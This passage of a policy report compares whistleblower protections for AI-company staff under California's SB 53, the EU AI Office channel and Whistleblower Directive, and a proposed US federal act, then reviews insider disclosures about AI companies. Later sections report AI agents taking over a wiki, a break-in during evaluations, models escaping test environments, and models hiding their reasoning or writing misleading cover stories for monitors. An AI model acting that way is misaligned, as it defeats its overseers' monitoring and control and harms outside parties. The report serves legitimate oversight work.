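Large frontier developers must also provide a way for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. Directors who received a warning this way would find it hard to deny later that they knew about it. The quarterly records could also help an authority that later investigates the company.

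LawAI praises the updates but doubts that reports will stay anonymous. A company can often guess who sent a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and the law does not expressly forbid it from trying. SB 53 also does not specify who must run the channel, so a company could have its own lawyers run it, and their duty is to the company. Reports to the Attorney General have no guarantee of anonymity or confidentiality, though SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

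SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the internal channel than for protection against retaliation. An employee may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but they are protected only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. LawAI warns that an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and then have no claim under SB 53.

### Proof, and what happens after retaliation

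An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger or violation, not proof of it. Luskin writes that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, which slightly overstates the requirement, since an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have had reasonable cause. But Luskin is right that companies tend to dispute the qualifications in a whistleblower law, and SB 53 has many.

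If the employer retaliates and the employee sues, the employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a company fires an engineer three weeks after a report and blames missed deadlines. The engineer doesn't have to prove that the report was the main reason, but the company would need strong evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway, such as a record of firing other people for similar delays.

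The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, for example to stop a dismissal. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. When it decides whether a temporary order is just, it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. A temporary order could be the most useful remedy, because a final judgment may take years.

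Employees who win their case can recover reasonable attorney's fees. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, but LawAI says a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages under existing Labor Code remedies, which SB 53 leaves available. An employee can therefore probably claim compensation, but may have to argue over which law provides it. Luskin also says SB 53 allows companies to require arbitration, which is usually private.

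State penalties for retaliation are low, with a maximum of $10,000 per violation according to LawAI. A large developer can face a penalty a hundred times as large for hiding an incident as for punishing the employee who revealed it.

For many AI employees, the greatest financial risk in reporting is losing their shares in the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that shares make up much of the pay at many leading labs and that staff can often sell them only in sales the company controls. SB 53 does not mention companies taking back shares. A court could treat taking them back as retaliation, but an employee with most of their savings in company stock may not want to be the test case.

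### How the Legislature narrowed the law

SB 53 started largely as a whistleblower bill. Its February 2025 draft had two main subjects, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB53*, 2025). The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. In June 2025, an expert group convened by Governor Newsom also recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Amendments between 2 and 5 September limited the special protection to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and narrowed the dangers they could report.

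Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who had been involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the newspaper that companies worried about bad publicity and trade secrets. Gandhi thought that the more people the law protected, the more might use that protection unfairly.

SB 53 protects reports to the government and within the company, not leaks to the press. This weakens the concern about trade secrets, because a contractor who used the law would not be handing them to a competitor. The newspaper also found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. Aircraft makers also have many trade secrets, though AI developers' secrets may be more valuable than those of railways.

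Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger or a violation that has not yet hurt anyone, so some of the criticism goes too far. The newspaper's comparison table says the law does not protect reports made before harm occurs, although the article itself acknowledges that employees can warn of a catastrophe in advance. The article appears to treat the list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, as a list of what employees may report, and Luskin makes a similar argument. In the enacted text, that list helps define who is a covered employee.

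LawAI's more favourable view of what employees may report is therefore closer to the text, but the critics are right about who may report. Neither Californian law protects contractors, and neither protects employees outside the safety-related roles who report a serious danger when no law has been broken. By contrast, LawAI notes, New York's general law covers contractors and protects reports of substantial dangers to the public.

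### The EU's whistleblower tool

The EU AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI (*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced*, 2025). AIWI gave the AI Office some advice on the channel's policies, so its praise is not wholly independent.

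The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose AI models, or to a company whose AI systems the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous.

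Each person who reports to the AI Office gets a secure inbox. The European Commission says they can use it to follow the progress of their report and answer questions without giving their name. This makes anonymous tips much easier to follow up, because the AI Office can ask which version of a model a document refers to, or who else saw a test. But it works only if the sender keeps checking the inbox.

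According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the matter is within its powers. It reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An employee who submits a report on Monday 1 February 2027 should therefore receive confirmation by 10 February, learn whether the matter is within the Office's powers by 19 February, and hear about any follow-up by early May, or early August in exceptional cases.

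AIWI says that three designated staff members receive all reports and that the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. It also says it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice.

### What the Whistleblower Directive adds

For just over eight months, confidentiality was the main protection for people who used the tool. Then, on 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law against retaliation, began to cover reports of AI Act violations. To be protected by the Directive, an employee who reported OpenAI's activity on the German wiki in May or June would have had to argue that it also breached rules the Directive already covered, such as those on data protection or information security. An employee who reports the same events today can instead argue that they violated the AI Act.

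The Directive protects a much wider group of people than SB 53 does. According to Koivula and Koch's guide, the Directive covers contractors, suppliers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as long as they learned the information through work. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. That could be important for couples who both work in AI. LawAI says such couples are common in the San Francisco area, and SB 53 does not address their situation.

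To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and concerned a breach of EU law covered by the Directive. They may report attempts to get around the purpose of a rule as well as direct breaches. They may reveal trade secrets if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. If the employer punishes them, it must prove that the punishment was unrelated to the report. Remedies include reinstatement and full back pay, and some countries offer additional damages.

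Employees can report inside the company, to an authority, or both. Companies with at least 50 staff must have an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months.

Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects some disclosures to the press or public. A whistleblower may go public if they have already reported and nobody has taken suitable action in time. They may also go public straight away if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or have reason to fear retaliation or collusion if they go to an authority. Countries have written these rules into national law differently, so an employee should get local advice before calling a journalist.

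A wider weakness is that the Directive takes effect through each country's own legislation. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries, including in their protection against retaliation. They also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their own laws. Engineers in Paris and Dublin who make identical reports could therefore have somewhat different rights.

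The Commission also invites reports through the tool about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, even if they don't break the AI Act. A whistleblower who reports such a danger gets confidentiality from the AI Office, but the Directive may not protect them from retaliation if no EU rule is at stake.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model, because it is disputed whether the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market. The Commission's view is that it does, so an employee who shares that view should have little trouble showing that it is reasonable, even if a court later disagrees.

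### Staff based outside the EU

People who work outside the EU, including in California, can use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive usually doesn't protect them. Koivula and Koch say EU law must govern the professional relationship. In their account, people of any citizenship qualify if they are based outside the EU under an EU employment contract or in the EU under a foreign one. AIWI gives a stricter test, that EU law must govern the contract itself, so an employee in Berlin with a Californian contract should check with a lawyer.

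This is a serious limit, since several leading developers have their main offices in California. AIWI suggests that some American staff could be protected by the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They would need information showing that the company had materially misled its shareholders, and would have to follow a separate procedure.

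California law is unlikely to protect employees who report to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports, and an employee would have to persuade a court that a European regulator counts as a government agency under section 1102.5. The main protection the AI Office offers staff in California is therefore that their employer may never find out who reported.

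### Complaint channels for other companies and the public

Companies that build products on another developer's general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission if they think the developer has broken the AI Act's rules on such models, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a reasoned explanation and the complainant's identity. A company that depends on the developer may hesitate to sign such a complaint. Members of the public have a different form, which also requires their name. It covers only AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive control, and not the rules on general-purpose models. The owner of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over therefore could not use it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report the incident. The owner could still write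 to the AI Office, but without the procedure that comes with a formal complaint.

### The proposed federal law

The US has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, records no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to a committee the day he introduced it. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

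In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described both as proposals, along with a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. If the final defence act omits the amendment, the bill's sponsors will have to start again, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Anyone advising an employee should check the defence act's text first.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might allow someone to steal advanced AI, and failures "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It explicitly permits reports to any member of Congress,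 which avoids the doubt about SB 53. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, and the employer could not force them into arbitration first.

| | SB 53 | California's general law | EU Directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Anyone who learned the information through work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
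| What may they report? | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Violations of law | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, poor responses to serious dangers, and lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI |
| Which outside authorities? | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency | National authorities, and the AI Office for AI Act breaches | Regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
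| May they go public? | No express protection | No express protection | Yes, under certain conditions | No express protection |

The phrase "appropriately respond" could greatly weaken the bill's protection for employees. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, point out that no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition and that the bill doesn't define it. An employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate. If an employee had warned the government in the week of OpenAI's outage on 5 July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have said that its repairs were an appropriate response, and the employee might have lost protection just before the break-in.

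The only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones, so an employee who revealed that a company had broken SB 53 would need to show a separate danger or federal violation. Gitau and colleagues recommend extending the bill to state AI laws and to staff of outside testing organisations, whom it leaves out because the developer does not pay them. They also want express protection for employees' shares and immigration status, since speaking up may put an employee's visa at risk as well as their salary.

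SB 53 handles secrecy agreements better than the federal bill does. The bill would make such an agreement unenforceable against someone who makes a protected disclosure, while SB 53 forbids developers to make one at all, at least with covered employees. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that sweeping secrecy agreements discourage people from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to follow an SEC rule that makes imposing such an agreement a violation in itself.

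Federal law could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June to override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it is a general employment law, but companies might have fewer AI-specific duties that employees could report them for violating.

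### An engineer in San Francisco

Suppose an engineer maintains the computing clusters at a large frontier developer in San Francisco. She has an ordinary Californian employment contract and is not on a safety team. While fixing a failed job, she opens the results of a test in which a new model gave expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Two weeks later, the company releases the model in the US and Europe. Its public report describes the other biological tests but not this one, and states that no result reached the company's danger threshold, which she believes is false.

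In California, she is probably not a covered employee. She could argue that keeping the test systems running helps to assess the risk, but relying on that argument would be unwise. Section 1102.5 is the safer route, so she needs a violation of law as well as a danger.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Leaving the worst result out of a summary could break both rules.

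The test might also have been faulty, or the company might have repeated it after adding safeguards and got a reassuring result. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect public safety, but they normally have to describe and justify the redaction, so the engineer should check whether the report mentions one. She doesn't have to rule out every innocent explanation before reporting, but checking the obvious ones would strengthen her claim to reasonable cause.

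The engineer's protection may depend on whether the company has released the model. Before release, the company would have no duty to publish these summaries, and leaving a result out of an internal document might not break any law. The engineer might then have no protection for reporting the danger, although a member of the safety team with the same information could still report it under SB 53.

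She can report to her manager, to someone in the company with authority to investigate, or to a government agency such as the Attorney General's office. She can also use the hotline. The company might not let her use the anonymous internal channel, because SB 53 requires access only for covered employees. She should write down the name and date of the test, what she saw, and the sentence in the public report that it contradicts. Koivula and Koch recommend a factual timeline and early legal advice, and warn that removing files improperly could weaken a whistleblower's protection.

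An employee who is not a "covered employee" under SB 53 can still sue if the company demotes her for reporting a violation of the law. LawAI says that any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 has the same favourable burden of proof and access to temporary court orders as covered employees. But no rule guarantees her monthly updates on her report or any reply from the Attorney General. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but keeping hers confidential would depend on other exemptions.

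*The EU.* Because she works for the developer, she can send the same information through the AI Office's tool. The model is on the EU market, so disputes about unreleased models don't affect her case. Leaving out a dangerous result suggests that the company may have neglected its duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office would tell her within fourteen working days whether it could deal with the matter, and its staff could send her questions through the inbox.

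However, the Directive would not protect her, because she works in California under a Californian contract. The company might also guess who she was, especially if its access logs showed that only a dozen people had opened the test results.

She would probably do best to report to both authorities. Reporting in California gives her a legal claim if the company retaliates, while the AI Office specialises in AI and can demand the test records. If she reported only to the AI Office and lost her job for it, she might have no claim in either place. If she were a contractor, SB 53 and section 1102.5 would not protect her, and the anonymous EU route would be much more attractive.

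### Figures on use

Neither California nor the Commission appears to have published figures on how often people use these channels, and the Commission's page on its tool gives no count of reports received. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed.

That report will count only some of what employees disclose. It can leave out reports from people like the San Francisco engineer, who rely on the general law, and reports that stay inside a company. A low number would therefore be as hard to interpret as a Cal OES summary with no incidents, unless the Attorney General also published the number of AI-related reports from other employees and contractors.

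The AI Office has no similar deadline, but it could publish the number of reports it receives, how many fall within its powers, and how many lead to a request for information. For comparison, Koivula and Koch report that the SEC's whistleblower programme has helped recover more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. The SEC pays whistleblowers, but neither the AI Office nor the proposed federal act would, so even a well-run AI channel may attract fewer reports.

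## What employees of AI companies have disclosed so far

Since 2024, employees have revealed a good deal about AI companies, mostly through newspapers, open letters and social media posts. Few are publicly known to have reported concerns to an authority, but authorities usually keep such reports confidential, so others may have done so too.

An employee may disclose a fact that others can check, such as that an executive sent an email turning down a request for more monitoring. The AI Office can demand a copy of that email. An employee may also disclose a judgement, such as a researcher's belief that people will lose control of AI. No document would settle whether the belief is correct, but a panel can ask the researcher what they saw that led them to it.

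| Disclosure | Fact or judgement? | Documents? | Who received it first? | What did officials do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, May 2024 | Fact | Yes, published | The press | US senators questioned OpenAI |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Mostly judgement | No | The public | No direct response known |
| Complaint about OpenAI's confidentiality terms, July 2024 | Fact | Not public | The SEC | Not public |
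| OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach, July 2024 | Fact | None published | The press | None known |
| Shortened safety tests at OpenAI, April 2025 | Fact | None published | The press | None known |
| Staff warnings about the pace of AI, July to October 2026 | Judgement | No | The public | California's lawsuit quotes OpenAI staff |
| Overruled warnings at OpenAI, September 2026 | Fact | Emails, which reporters saw | Executives, then the press | 20 members of Congress questioned OpenAI |
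| Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | Both | None published | The press | None known by early December |

### The 2024 disclosures about OpenAI

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. Vox reported on the agreements that May and then published company documents about them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. Because the documents were public, OpenAI could not easily dispute the story. However, they covered only what staff could say and contained nothing about the dangers of a model.

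In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They described no particular model, test or incident, so an authority had nothing to investigate. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The signatories had asked for an anonymous way to reach a company's board and regulators. SB 53 now requires large developers to provide part of this, an anonymous internal channel.

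A month later, The Washington Post reported the best-known disclosure to an authority, a complaint by whistleblowers to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and severance agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower payments. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC rarely comments on complaints, so outsiders can't tell whether it found a violation.

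That same month, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of staff discussions about its technology. Executives told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual without links to a foreign government. Two people told the newspaper about the incident more than a year after it happened. Today, a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would probably have five days to report such an incident. SB 53 would not require a report, because nobody was hurt.

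### From 2025 to the summer of 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of some models from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. A system card gives test results but may not show how rushed the testers were, so a panel could check both claims by asking for the date testers first had access to the final version, the release date, and a list of the tests they ran in between.

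Dismissals are harder to learn from. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right about the dismissal, but a panel could still check whether her concerns about the product were sound.

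The following month, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within days of each other (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). An employee who resigns gives something up, so a resignation is decent evidence that the concern is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is right.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer, who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued Elon Musk's company xAI in June. A lawsuit over a dismissal can reveal a lot about safety because each side can usually demand documents from the other, and some of these may enter the public court file. But it can take years, and a settlement may keep the documents private.

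A panel collecting such cases should also look up an Anthropic whistleblower's testimony about AI risks. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* includes a video about the testimony.

### Staff who gave public warnings in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that AI research carried out by AI could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories include senior leaders such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The list of names may be more useful to a panel than the statement, because it identifies insiders who are already willing to discuss these risks in public.

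Employees spoke more bluntly in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

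A panel can't verify a 10% chance of extinction, but it could come close to checking Hubinger's remark about the missing plan, since the AI Office could ask Anthropic for whatever plan it has. The remark is also fairly credible because it came from the person responsible for the work and reflected badly on his employer.

Senior staff who issue warnings are not necessarily speaking against their company's interests, though, because a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who said that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

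At the start of October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and called for AI labs to operate like nuclear plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he made the argument in The Atlantic, where he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (*OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). His argument is mainly opinion, but someone in his former job probably knows which safety results the company decided not to publish, so a panel could learn more from interviewing him than from his essay.

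These warnings had some effect. Euractiv reported in mid-September that the leaders of major labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to step up their safety efforts after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because China would not join one. In November, the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI quoted current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The quotation helps explain why the state considers the case urgent, but it doesn't prove anything about what OpenAI did.

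### The overruled warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported on emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of the article. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

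OpenAI had already admitted in August that it did not run its monitoring software on the evaluations that led to the break-in. The emails suggest that executives knew about a gap in monitoring and accepted it to save time. The article does not establish that the employees were writing about the same evaluations, so an authority should ask for the full exchange. It should also ask what happened next, because the claim that OpenAI added no security measures comes from the employees.

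Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives took up the story a month later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from one of them, Greg Casar, did not mention the employees' warnings. The lawmakers could spot this omission only because someone had talked to the press. The AI Office could make a similar check by comparing the emails with what OpenAI told it in response to the August requests for information.

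### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the two organisations whose researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

Accounts of why the researchers lost their jobs conflict. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and described a pattern of misconduct without giving details. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to Constantin's article on the House letter, OpenAI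 reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the three outside investigators. Many people use disappearing messages for privacy, but such messages also prevent a company from checking what its staff shared.

The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's internal safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say that Wang had permission to access the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked for the access to end, and, after accidentally opening a sensitive email, reported it within minutes. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended the dismissals as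 a response to a "breach of trust".

A panel can use the letter without settling this dispute. The letter mentions that Korbak worked on finding out why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so the AI Office could ask for that analysis. It also mentions that OpenAI was still developing its policies on contact with the outside investigators during the investigation. OpenAI staff may therefore not have known what they could tell the investigators, which matters for anyone who relies on the investigators' report.

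It is doubtful that the three legally count as whistleblowers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation. The House Democrats nevertheless called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Their letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI did not have to answer.

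### The Axios report on unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several also felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

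The article's sources also said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Neither company denies any of this in the reply Mills reports. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

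With two dozen sources, the worry is unlikely to be one person's grudge. But they are a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and some of them work elsewhere. They may also have drawn on the same few internal tests, in which case a panel should not count their accounts as two dozen separate observations. Employees who own shares could gain if investors hear that their company has astonishing models, or lose if investors hear that it can't sell them, so their financial motives are unclear.

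Based on the article, an authority could ask each company which models have got out of a test environment since the summer, in how many test runs, and how often a model's written reasoning did not match what it did. California may already have some of this information, because a model that misleads the people monitoring it could fall under SB 53's deception category.

The EU's scientific panel held its November meeting the day before the article appeared. Loss of control was already on the panel's agenda, so the article could help the panel decide which models to ask about first.

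### What insiders know and what they get wrong

Incident reports describe events, so they rarely cover decisions that have not yet led to one. Employees can describe these decisions while there is still time to change them. They know which models exist without a system card, which warnings executives overruled, and which tests the company shortened. Developers have no general duty to publish this information, and outside investigators may have agreed not to ask about it.

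Insiders are a much poorer source of precise, current technical data. The Axios article does not identify any model version or give any test results. Most employees see only part of a company's work, and what former employees know goes out of date. The New York Times published the warnings about monitoring months after the employees gave them, and OpenAI has since changed its monitoring. The emails are therefore good evidence of how executives made a decision, but not of how well OpenAI monitors its models now.

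The dispute over OpenAI's Astra model shows that a leak can be roughly right but unreliable on details. On 1 September, The Information reported security concerns about a secret technique behind the model. Korbak and colleagues, who worry about the same risk, refer to the article's "supposed" new architectures, which suggests that they don't fully accept its description. But according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), the paper OpenAI published with Astra acknowledged that the model is harder to monitor. A panel that had read the leak would have known what to look for in OpenAI's paper, but should have relied on the paper for technical details.

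### Why employees stay silent

Kokotajlo's case showed the financial risk of speaking up. OpenAI has dropped those terms, but employees who speak up may still risk their shares, and confidentiality agreements also deter them. Foreign staff may also worry about their visas. In the US, workers on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days to find a new employer if they lose their jobs.

Other employees don't know whether their concern is reportable. The signatories of the 2024 letter feared risks that didn't involve breaking any law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late changes to SB 53 that left many staff unsure whether the law's special protection covers them. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely may also assume that a colleague who knows more has already dealt with it.

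The survey evidence is thin. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* draws on the group's survey of people inside leading AI companies. One respondent did not know their company's whistleblowing procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another would not approach a regulator without knowing the right person or agency to contact. The group also reports that an "extremely low" percentage trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on reports, but it gives no figure. It wrote this before SB 53 passed and the AI Office opened its tool. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried, so the results can help explain why some employees stay silent but can't show how many do.

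Internal policies could remove some of this doubt. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its non-disparagement agreements. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

But a policy is of little use if staff don't know about it or don't trust it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative suggests a test in which a company must show that 90% of a random sample of its employees can correctly answer 80% of questions about their reporting options. A panel could ask developers for these figures, as well as how many internal reports they received and how many led to a change. Having someone to tell, as the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives did, doesn't guarantee a change.

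The October firings may make employees more reluctant to speak. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers are now afraid to, because conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. The group is hardly neutral, but its request for clear written rules on working with outside safety organisations is sensible whoever is right about the firings. Such rules would also help OpenAI, which could then cite the rule an employee had broken.

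### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could copy a training method, and a hostile government could use details of a company's network to steal its models. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in the OpenAI case was about the architecture of the company's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to control who saw it, even if the researchers meant well.

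Companies can also argue that partial disclosures are misleading. An alarming transcript may come from a test designed to produce one, and a leaked email may leave out the meeting where executives fixed the problem. Leaks can also damage safety work. Korbak and colleagues complain that the article about Astra undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor.

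Koch and two co-authors who have worked at an AI lab or support whistleblowers reply that companies left to police themselves share only what they want to. OpenAI had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", then fired staff who worked closely with evaluators. Koch also points to OpenAI's delays in disclosing the Hugging Face and wiki incidents. The New York Times article also weakens the security argument. Outside researchers told the newspaper that bugs had let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages and that the company at first disregarded their reports.

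The case for secrecy is strong when an employee wants to publish network diagrams or training methods, but weak when the information is that executives rejected a warning or cut a test short, because a competitor learns almost nothing from that. It is also weak when the disclosure goes to an authority that can protect trade secrets, such as the AI Office or California's Attorney General. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups. This view has some merit, since a company can't easily check how such a group stores what it receives. But if companies want concerned employees to avoid journalists and outside researchers, they need to make it safe and worthwhile to go to the authorities. If a company believes a partial disclosure is misleading, it can give the authority the rest of the information.

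## How much goes unreported

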